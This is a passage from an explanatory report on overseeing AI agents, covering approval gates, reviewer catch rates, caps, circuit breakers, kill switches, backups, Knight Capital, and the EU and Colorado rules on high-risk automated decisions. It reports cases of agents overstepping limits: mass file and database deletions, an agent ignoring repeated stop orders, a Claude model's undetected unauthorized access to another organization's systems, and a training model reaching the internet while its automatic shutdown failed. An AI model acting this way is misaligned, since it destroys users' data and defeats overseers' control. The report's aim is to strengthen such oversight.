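A reviewer may also not know what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's own settings make it delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

A system called Caper first runs the command in an isolated environment with no network connection, then gives the reviewer a short list of the effects, such as which files changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, the method used by Anthropic's auto mode ended in harm 62.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for Caper. Both used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the first figure does not measure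 auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks when it had only the conversation and the command, but only 1.0% when it also had the effects.

A trial run works for computer files, but it can't undo a bank transfer or an email. For a refund, the nearest equivalent is a preview from the payment service that shows the exact amount and card before any money moves.

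### Rules written in advance

Standing rules are meant to avoid relying on either tired people or fallible models. A person decides once, while paying attention, and software applies the decision from then on. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email and travel errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the others to the participant. The third group first wrote a standing rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending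 or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with the automated reviewer blocked 53.9%. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than those with the automated reviewer. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the pattern was similar without them.

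The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 only required the assistant to ask before acting. Another 16 prohibited actions, and 10 allowed them. The assistant still had to request approval for most overreaching actions, and participants approved two-thirds of these requests. In total, 148 overreaching actions went ahead in this group, 133 of them with a participant's approval.

Yan could not determine why people with standing rules approved more often when asked. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but the comparison covers only actions they had chosen to be asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

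Firm rules also have a drawback, since the "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and no necessary actions. But 23 of 35 people, who could not know in advance which requests would come up, chose "ask."

Claude Code users often approve too much in advance. According to Anthropic, nearly half of those who use it from the command line have written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Many of these rules cover everything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

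A standing rule is useful only if it is narrow enough that someone is willing to make it final. For example, "Never refund to a card that did not pay for the order" settles a case, while "ask about unusual refunds" creates more prompts. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on a person's repeated approvals. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, in which case the proposed rules would be based on inattention. Yan's proposal does at least require the person to confirm each rule.

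### Why people did better in Yan's study

Yan's participants blocked overreach at more than four times the rate that Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, while Anthropic's testers were working on code when the prompts interrupted them.

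Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions," while the testers had to interpret a command. Yan's session had only 18 actions and took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. They also soon had reason to be suspicious, because 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. Each tester saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work.

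Failure also means something different in the two studies. Approving a destructive command in Anthropic's study was clearly a mistake. In Yan's, participants were deciding on their own behalf, and some may have wanted what the assistant offered. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the blocking rate was about 68%.

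Yan's experiment also does not show that people outperform automated reviewers. The model in the experiment could not block anything. It correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Auto mode's fallback to manual approval has the same weakness, since the person making the final decision may approve an overreaching action.

### What a weak review is worth

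The measured catch rates can now go into the earlier threshold for when an agent should ask. In terms of the agent's chance of error, review pays only when:

share of errors caught × chance of an error × loss > cost of the review

In the earlier example of a $5,000 refund and a $2 review, a perfect reviewer is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 0.04%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is worth paying for only when that chance is above 0.29%, which is 2 / (0.136 × 5,000).

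| Who reviews | Share of errors caught | Error chance above which a $2 review pays |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 0.04% |
| Yan's participants approving every action | 59.6% | 0.07% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.29% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's testers as a second check after auto mode | 0.6% | 7% |

The last row uses the six commands that only people blocked. An agent that gets 7% of its $5,000 refunds wrong should not be paying them, so having people routinely click to approve actions adds almost nothing once there is a good automated reviewer. These rates come from different tests with different kinds of errors, and a shop's own employees could do better or worse.

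If a review catches few errors, that is a reason to try improving it before dropping it. Suppose the agent gets one $5,000 refund in a thousand wrong, for an expected loss of $5 per refund. A $2 review that catches 13.6% of errors saves only 68 cents per refund, while a slower $4 review that catches 90% saves $4.50. An automated reviewer with auto mode's 89% catch rate would save $4.45, probably for a few cents, but only if it caught wrong refunds as reliably as dangerous commands.

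### Fewer approvals, better placed

Asking people for approval less often can improve their review. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. People seem to engage more with a plan, which describes the whole task and comes before the work is under way.

The two rejection rates do not measure the same thing, though. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who turns down a plan can tell Claude what to change, so many rejections are probably revisions unrelated to safety. The first option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode. An agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it, so someone or something still has to check the actions that follow.

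Several companies now require human approval only for certain actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. Microsoft argues that agents should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

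For long tasks, a company also has to choose when the agent should ask for approval. Small error rates add up over many steps, so a person who checks only at the end will often have to find the first mistake in the record and have the agent redo everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that weighs the time each check takes against the expected time spent finding and repairing errors. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred the model's intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them.

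That model minimizes the user's time and assumes the user can recognize an error. It has no term for harm, so a shop that used it would still need a check immediately before any step it could not reverse, even if the model scheduled the next check for later. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should state whether the user can undo an action, which would help people decide where to focus their attention.

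Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving every step. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in.

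That interpretation is plausible, but few of the interruptions may have been about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. Interrupting works only if the damage happens slowly enough for someone to notice, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

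The agent can also stop to ask the user for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users who turn it on gain a reviewer but may lose some of the questions that would have shown them what they had not specified.

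A company that has people approve an agent's actions can measure how often they catch its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. The refund shop could slip 20 false claims into a month of requests, with the payments disabled. If the employee approved 18 of them, the shop would know that its reviewer catches about 10% of errors. At that rate, a $2 check on a $60 refund saves money only if the agent is wrong more than a third of the time.

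## Limiting, stopping and undoing actions

Some wrong actions will get past every permission and approval gate. The damage then depends on how fast the harm builds up and how long it takes a person or a program to end it:

Loss before a halt = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose the refund agent misreads a new returns policy and pays one wrong $60 refund a minute. An employee notices after four hours and takes five minutes to shut the agent down, so the shop loses $14,700 on 245 refunds. An instant shutdown would have saved only $300 of that. Checking the refunds once an hour would have limited the loss to $3,900.

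The formula counts the loss before anyone recovers any of it, and it leaves out any harm that the stop itself causes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars through ordinary trading software with no AI in it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the SEC, puts the loss at more than $460 million, though many accounts put it at about $440 million.

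Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician updating it missed one of eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a switch that had once turned that code on. The old code originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was full, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. Before the market opened, Knight received 212 small orders that went to this server, which kept trading on them after filling them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades and lost Knight an average of about $170,000 a second.

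Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time. A monitoring screen then showed senior staff that unwanted shares were piling up, but it did not display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the trading. It had no procedure for disconnecting the software, so its engineers looked for the fault while the trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running the old code too.

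Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. At the average pace of this trading, the account would have reached an enforced limit within a second. If the loss were proportional to the position, it would have been about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent.

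A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. In the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges of violating it (SEC, 2013).

### Harm that outruns a halt

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The post has since disappeared, and that developer's account is the only source for the figures.

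OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers work on OpenAI's research computers, so comparisons with a broker or a developer's PC apply only to the speed of stopping.

| Time from first harm to halt | Knight Capital, at $170,000 a second | File deletion, at 468 files a second |
|---|---|---|
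| 1 second | $170,000 | 468 files |
| 35 seconds | $6 million | 16,400 files |
| 95 seconds (a minute to notice and decide, then 35 seconds) | $16 million | 44,500 files |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | All 48,218 files, after 103 seconds |

These figures assume that harm builds up evenly, which it probably did not at Knight. They also overstate how much a halt would have helped in the developer's case. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report on the deletion, the damage came from a cleanup script that the agent had written. Once running, the script needed nothing more from the model, so stopping the model's output would not have saved the remaining files.

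OpenAI's 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to intervene. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures, announced by the company in August, under which monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the run. If both steps took the full time, the last 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. Noticing a problem can take far longer, as in a case Anthropic disclosed in July and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions, where a Claude model's unauthorized access to another organization's systems went undetected for months.

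A company can estimate how long it has to halt a system, and so whether a halt would be useful, by dividing the largest loss it could tolerate by the rate of harm. A shop willing to lose $1,000 to wrong refunds at $60 a minute has almost 17 minutes to notice and stop them, which an attentive employee could manage. A developer willing to lose 100 files at 468 a second has about a fifth of a second to do the same.

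Stopping a system can contain harm that builds up slowly through small actions, but not harm that a single action completes, such as publishing a customer list or deleting a database, because there is nothing to notice until the damage is done. Only a limit set in advance helps in those cases, or when a system takes many small actions at machine speed.

Shu and Wei would give an AI system no authority over irreversible decisions, which they define as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, legal, financial or political. Two other rules would deny it control over critical resources and over the growth of its own powers. They prove that people stay in control under these three rules, even if nobody can show that the system is always right. The theorem adds little to its assumptions, since the rules themselves keep the system's power low. The definition of an irreversible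 decision sets no threshold for "large," so a company would have to choose one.

### Caps and circuit breakers

A cap on amount limits the loss even if nobody notices a problem. If a program had limited Claude Code to 7,300 deletions, roughly the number the cleanup needed, at least 40,900 of the working files would have survived. A cap on rate gives people more time to notice. At 100 deletions a minute, a developer who took ten minutes to notice and stop the agent would have lost no more than 1,000 files, but a correct cleanup would have taken 73 minutes.

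Caps suit countable actions with a known normal range, such as refunds, trades and outgoing emails. They do little when the harm depends on content, because a single email within the cap can expose the whole customer list.

An automatic circuit breaker stops an agent when some measurement leaves its normal range, which removes most of the delay in noticing a problem. The choice of measurement matters. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its software with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the software sending the trades. Knight had automatic shutdowns, but only for certain strategies of one trading group. The refund shop could compare refunds with returned parcels and stop paying when refunds well exceeded returns.

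A sensitive circuit breaker interrupts good work, and staff who tire of resetting it may raise the threshold until it never trips. An outsider might also trip it deliberately, for instance by flooding the shop with false claims so that honest customers go unpaid. The breaker would miss errors that don't change the totals it monitors, such as when an agent makes the usual number of refunds but sends them to the wrong customers.

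OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such a stop needs regular testing. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in an earlier incident, monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

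### Practicing on a copy, or waiting

In a dry run, software lists what an agent would do without doing it. With staging, the agent works on a copy, and someone checks the result before moving it to the live system. Like Caper's trial runs, both methods suit files, code and databases, but not a negotiation with a supplier, because the supplier can't be copied.

InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) reports that the developer who lost the files had asked the agent to stage its work by copying the necessary files, repairing and testing the copies, and leaving the originals alone. Ten such tasks had gone well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the live files. Its cleanup followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. A dry run that followed the same pointers would have listed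 more than seven times as many files as expected, but someone would still have had to check the count.

Staging can also fail when test data reaches live systems. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery. On Monday, one of its trading desks was still using the test data and quoted live prices from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million as a result. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems needed better controls.

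A separate folder therefore gives live files only weak protection. The agent should work under an account that can read the live files but not change them, so that the operating system blocks accidental deletions. Tests of the safeguards should run under the same restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what can happen without it.

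Where a copy is no help, a delay may be. If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours and can cancel it during that time, the loss becomes:

Loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop − delay), or nothing if the delay is longer

The shop would then lose nothing if the employee noticed the wrong refunds after four hours, but six days of them could still go out if the employee checked only once a week. Delays suit payments, deletions and routine email, and Railway's 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's database. They don't suit urgent security fixes or fire alarms, where waiting causes harm. A delay also doesn't help if nobody uses it. Knight received 97 warning emails almost an hour and a half ahead but didn't act on them.

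### Reversal and compensation

Reversing an action puts things back as they were, such as by restoring a deleted file from a copy. Compensating for an action leaves it in place and adds another to offset it. Apologizing for a mistaken email is compensation, because the recipient has already read the email.

| Action | Reversal | Compensation | Most useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Restore a separate copy | Rebuild it from other material | A backup the agent cannot reach |
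| Sending an email | None once someone has read it | A correction or an apology | A short hold before sending |
| Paying a wrong refund | Sometimes, if the customer or bank cooperates | Write off the loss or offset it later | A cap and a hold |
| Buying shares | Rarely | Sell them at the current price | An enforced position limit |
| Revealing private data | None | Warn and help the people affected | No access to the data |
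| Moving a machine | Its position, but not an injury | Medical care and damages | Limits on speed and force |

Compensation can be expensive, as it was for Knight. After stopping the software, the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, which it could exit only at market prices. Its trading had also moved those prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors had traded at the distorted prices, and some gained while others lost.

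Backups can fully reverse changes to data, but not other actions, and only if the agent can't destroy the backups. A program called Git kept earlier versions of the developer's project on the same machine. The deletion left many of the file names in Git's index but destroyed the stored contents needed to restore the files. A backup is safer in storage that blocks deletions for a set period and requires a credential the agent doesn't have.

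Backups can also fail when no AI agent is involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and blamed human error, with no AI involved. TV4's program director said a backup had failed. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that a production company let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the fully edited season. Aftonbladet estimated the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

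The case is therefore poor evidence about agents but good evidence about backups. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, although the re-edit pushed its launch into 2027. A company can find out whether a backup works only by restoring from it. It should also time the restoration, because PocketOS's data came back too late for Saturday's customers.

Undoing an action is itself an action and can go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a case in which an agent trying to undo an error mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. After a serious error, it is usually safer to cut off the agent's access first and then have a person plan the repair. Knight Capital's engineers instead tried to repair their software while it was still trading.

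### A stop that works without the agent

An agent may ignore a request to stop for the same reason that it went wrong. It may have lost the relevant instruction, or it may not read new messages until a long command finishes. OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email while she typed several orders to stop. Users also can't rely on the agent to warn them in time. Claude Code told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but it had already deleted the files.

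The stop therefore has to act on something the agent doesn't control. The shop could end the agent's process, revoke its credential or have the payment service reject its requests. Ending the process may leave a script or a helper agent running. If the payment service checks the credential on each request, revoking it stops everything that depends on it. However, this does not recall payments the bank has already accepted. A shop that wants to be sure should end the process, revoke the credential and then look for payments still in progress.

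OpenAI built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room goes down. A model therefore could not keep running by disabling it, and a crash would not leave models running without a working way to stop them. But a fault in Control Room also interrupts good work.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent can leave a job half done. Suppose the shop's agent is moving customer accounts to a new system, and someone halts it after it has deleted an account from the old system but before it has created the replacement. The customer now has no account. Within a single database, engineers can group such steps into a transaction, so all of them take effect or none do. A transaction rarely extends across two companies' systems, so the agent has to work in an order that is safe to interrupt. Here, it should create and check the new account before it deletes the old one. Software outside the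 agent should also log each completed step, so that a person can finish or reverse the job without guessing.

If someone halts the agent after it sends a refund but before the bank confirms the payment, nobody at the shop knows whether the customer has the money. Paying again might pay her twice. The shop can safely retry if each refund has a unique reference, the retry uses the same reference, and the bank refuses to process a reference twice.

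Some physical systems have no safe resting state. A factory robot can usually freeze in place, unless it is holding a load over someone. But a car that stops in a highway lane is a hazard, an aircraft cannot stop in midair, and a ventilator must keep delivering breaths. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control Room's rule of going silent on failure would be dangerous in any system without a safe resting state.

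When such systems stop the agent, they must hand control to something else. A simple controller might steer the car to the shoulder or keep the ventilator at a fixed rhythm until a clinician arrives. It should run on separate hardware and not depend on the agent for anything, including the latest reading of the car's speed or the patient's pressure. A person can serve as the fallback only if they can take over in time, which a driver who has not been watching the road may be unable to do.

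## Which automated judgments count as high-risk

Caps, delays and stops limit an AI system's actions, but its judgments can harm someone even when it takes no action. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a model ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and hires one person. The recruiter formally makes the decision, but if 60 of the applicants were strong and the model put only 40 of them in the top 50, the recruiter never saw the other 20. Reading the 50 more carefully would not have helped those 20 applicants, and neither would an approval gate on job offers.

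Scores and filters similarly determine which options a person considers, or how good each one looks, before that person decides. Courts and lawmakers have had to work out how strong this influence must be before strict rules apply.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

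Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The German court that heard OQ's case saw a gap in this protection. If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

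The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so it did not matter that bank staff were involved, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

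Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly consented to. The ruling therefore did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reports that the case went back to the German court, which had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and whether an exception applied.

Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is also hard to measure. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might have refused most of them anyway. A better measure is how often changing the score changes the decision. A bank could give its staff the same applications with and without scores. If staff refused 90% of low-scoring applicants when they saw the score and 60% when they didn't, the score would account for about a third of those refusals.

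### Five tests, and three uses of one model

A judgment can strongly influence someone without being high-risk, as when a film recommendation affects what they watch. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act sets out criteria for adding uses to the law's high-risk list. Five of them are useful for identifying high-risk judgments, even outside the EU.

Severity is how much a wrong judgment would harm the person. Reversibility here means whether that person can get back what they lost. An agency can change "denied" to "approved" in a second, but that will not return an apartment the claimant lost while waiting for the benefit. Dependence is whether the person has any alternative. A shopper can go to another store, but a benefit claimant usually has only one agency to ask.

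To contest a judgment, someone has to know about it, learn what it was based on and reach a person who can change it. The last test is how many people the judgment affects. A flawed ranking tool that 500 employers use can reject the same person repeatedly, whereas one recruiter's prejudice affects only one employer's applicants.

The same language model can get very different results on these tests depending on how it is used. The employer with 1,000 applicants might have it draft rejection letters after the recruiter has decided, rank the applicants for the recruiter, or decide by itself which of them to reject.

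| Test | Drafting a rejection letter | Ranking applicants | Rejecting applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low, since the recruiter has already decided | High for strong applicants below the cutoff | High for strong applicants it rejects |
| Reversibility | The employer can send a corrected letter | Only until the employer fills the job | Only until the employer fills the job |
| Dependence | Low, since the letter does not affect the decision | High if other employers use the same tool | High if other employers use the same tool |
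| Ability to contest | The applicant can read the letter and query it | Poor, since applicants rarely see their rank | Better, if the employer discloses that software rejected them |
| Number affected | Everyone who receives a letter with the same mistake | The 950 applicants whom the recruiter never reads about | Everyone the model rejects |

Only the model that rejects applicants has the authority to carry out a decision. But ranking applicants is much closer to rejecting them than to drafting the letter on every test, and it may be the hardest of the three to contest. Drafting the letter is low-risk only if the recruiter supplies the reasons. If the model invents one, such as a missing license, a qualified applicant may not apply again.

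The Act does not weight its criteria, and a good result on one should not cancel a bad result on another. A system that chooses which of four patients gets the last intensive-care bed affects few people, but the possible harm is severe enough to justify strict safeguards.

### How the AI Act classifies systems

The AI Act classifies a system by what its provider, usually the developer, intends it to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk category. Under one, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside body to assess it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the draft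 guidelines separate safety functions from optimization and quality control. Software that stops a machine when a hand comes near would presumably count as a safety function, while software that only tunes the machine's speed to save energy would not.

The other route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses the Act names in each area count. They include evaluating job candidates, scoring an individual's creditworthiness, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and prioritizing emergency calls.

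Whether a system is on this list does not depend on its authority to act. PocketOS's coding agent could delete a company's entire database, but coding for a car-rental service is probably not on the list. The refund agent would not be on it either, even if it treated honest customers unfairly, because a refund for a kettle is not an essential service. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list even if it has no tools. A company that relied on the Act's categories alone could therefore give a dangerous agent too much access.

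Article 6(3) exempts some systems with listed uses because they do not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
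- prepares material for an assessment without evaluating the case

These exemptions are narrow, as the European Commission's examples from recruitment show. Software can qualify if it schedules interviews, confirms professional licenses against a register or acknowledges applications by email, and probably also if it drafts a rejection letter for a decision the recruiter has already made. Software that produces suitability scores or a shortlist does not qualify.

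A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Ranking job applicants nearly always involves it. Providers decide whether their system qualifies for the exemption, but under the draft they have to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule that decision, and can penalize providers who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

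### A person in the loop, and agents in a chain

Under the draft, a hiring tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the use is on the list. It can matter for the exemption, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The European Commission gives the example of a background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. Although a person formally reviews the results, the tool is still high-risk because the labels heavily influence who advances.

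A provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a judgment among several agents. One agent might extract facts from applications, another compare them with the job description, and a third book interviews with the best matches. Extraction and booking could each qualify for the exemption on their own, but the draft treats the agents as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural part can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the assessment of a person's case.

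These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026. It extended the consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. By early December, only the draft was available.

### What providers and deployers must do

High-risk status brings duties, not a ban. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) names technical documentation and human oversight among the core obligations. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements for the system itself. For the ranking tool, they would mean roughly the following:

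| Requirement | What it means for a tool that ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider looks for foreseeable harms, such as ranking disabled applicants lower, and reduces them throughout the tool's life |
| Data | The training and test data are relevant and represent the people the tool will rank |
| Documentation and instructions | Authorities can check the design, and employers learn what the tool can and can't do |
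| Logs | The tool automatically records events, so that someone can trace a problem |
| Human oversight | A recruiter can understand the ranking, disregard it and stop the tool |
| Accuracy and security | The tool performs well enough for its purpose and withstands errors and attacks |

The employer is a deployer, meaning an organization that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. They must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, although those people may still miss errors. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

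These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission notes that a system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

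The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard only in October 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses in the EU also lobbied for a two-year pause. Until December 2027, an applicant in OQ's position has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, and the SCHUFA ruling.

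### Colorado's rules for decisions

Colorado passed its own law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 but, under pressure, replaced it before it took effect. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticized the law as excessive regulation, a large AI developer sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case against the state (Holland & Knight, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

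The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exceptions for some industries that have their own rules. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, but a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

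A tool comes under the law if it "materially influences" one of these decisions. Its output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Ranking or rejecting applicants meets this test, but drafting a letter to communicate a decision does not.

People affected by a covered tool get four protections:

- The employer or other deployer has to give notice that it uses such a tool, which it can do through a prominent public notice.
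- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it has to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language.
- The person can have incorrect personal data corrected.
- The person can ask for a human review, which the deployer has to provide "to the extent commercially reasonable."

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the tool's output. But if all 950 applicants below the cutoff asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the employer would need about 158 hours, and might well argue that this was not commercially reasonable.

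The right to correction would let someone in OQ's position correct a debt she never owed, but it does not require anyone to correct an opinion, prediction or score. Companies can also withhold trade secrets, but must tell the person they have done so. Only the state attorney general can enforce these rights, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The law does not require anyone to test whether a tool is accurate.

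### Should rules attach to the system or the decision?

Someone wrongly refused a job suffers the same loss whether a language model, a spreadsheet or a biased manager caused it. Rules about decisions apply in all three cases, without restricting harmless uses of the same software. They also take account of how an employer actually uses a tool, which the provider may not know. For example, a ranking model that works well for nurses may work badly for pilots.

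Rights that apply only after an adverse decision help only the people who use them. Suppose a ranking tool wrongly excludes 200 people, 5% of them ask for a review, and half of those reviews succeed. Only five of the 200 get another chance. Testing that cut the errors by a tenth before release would have helped 20. An applicant also can't tell from her own rejection whether the tool ranks women lower than men, but a provider or large employer can compare thousands of cases. The provider can then fix the fault for every customer at once.

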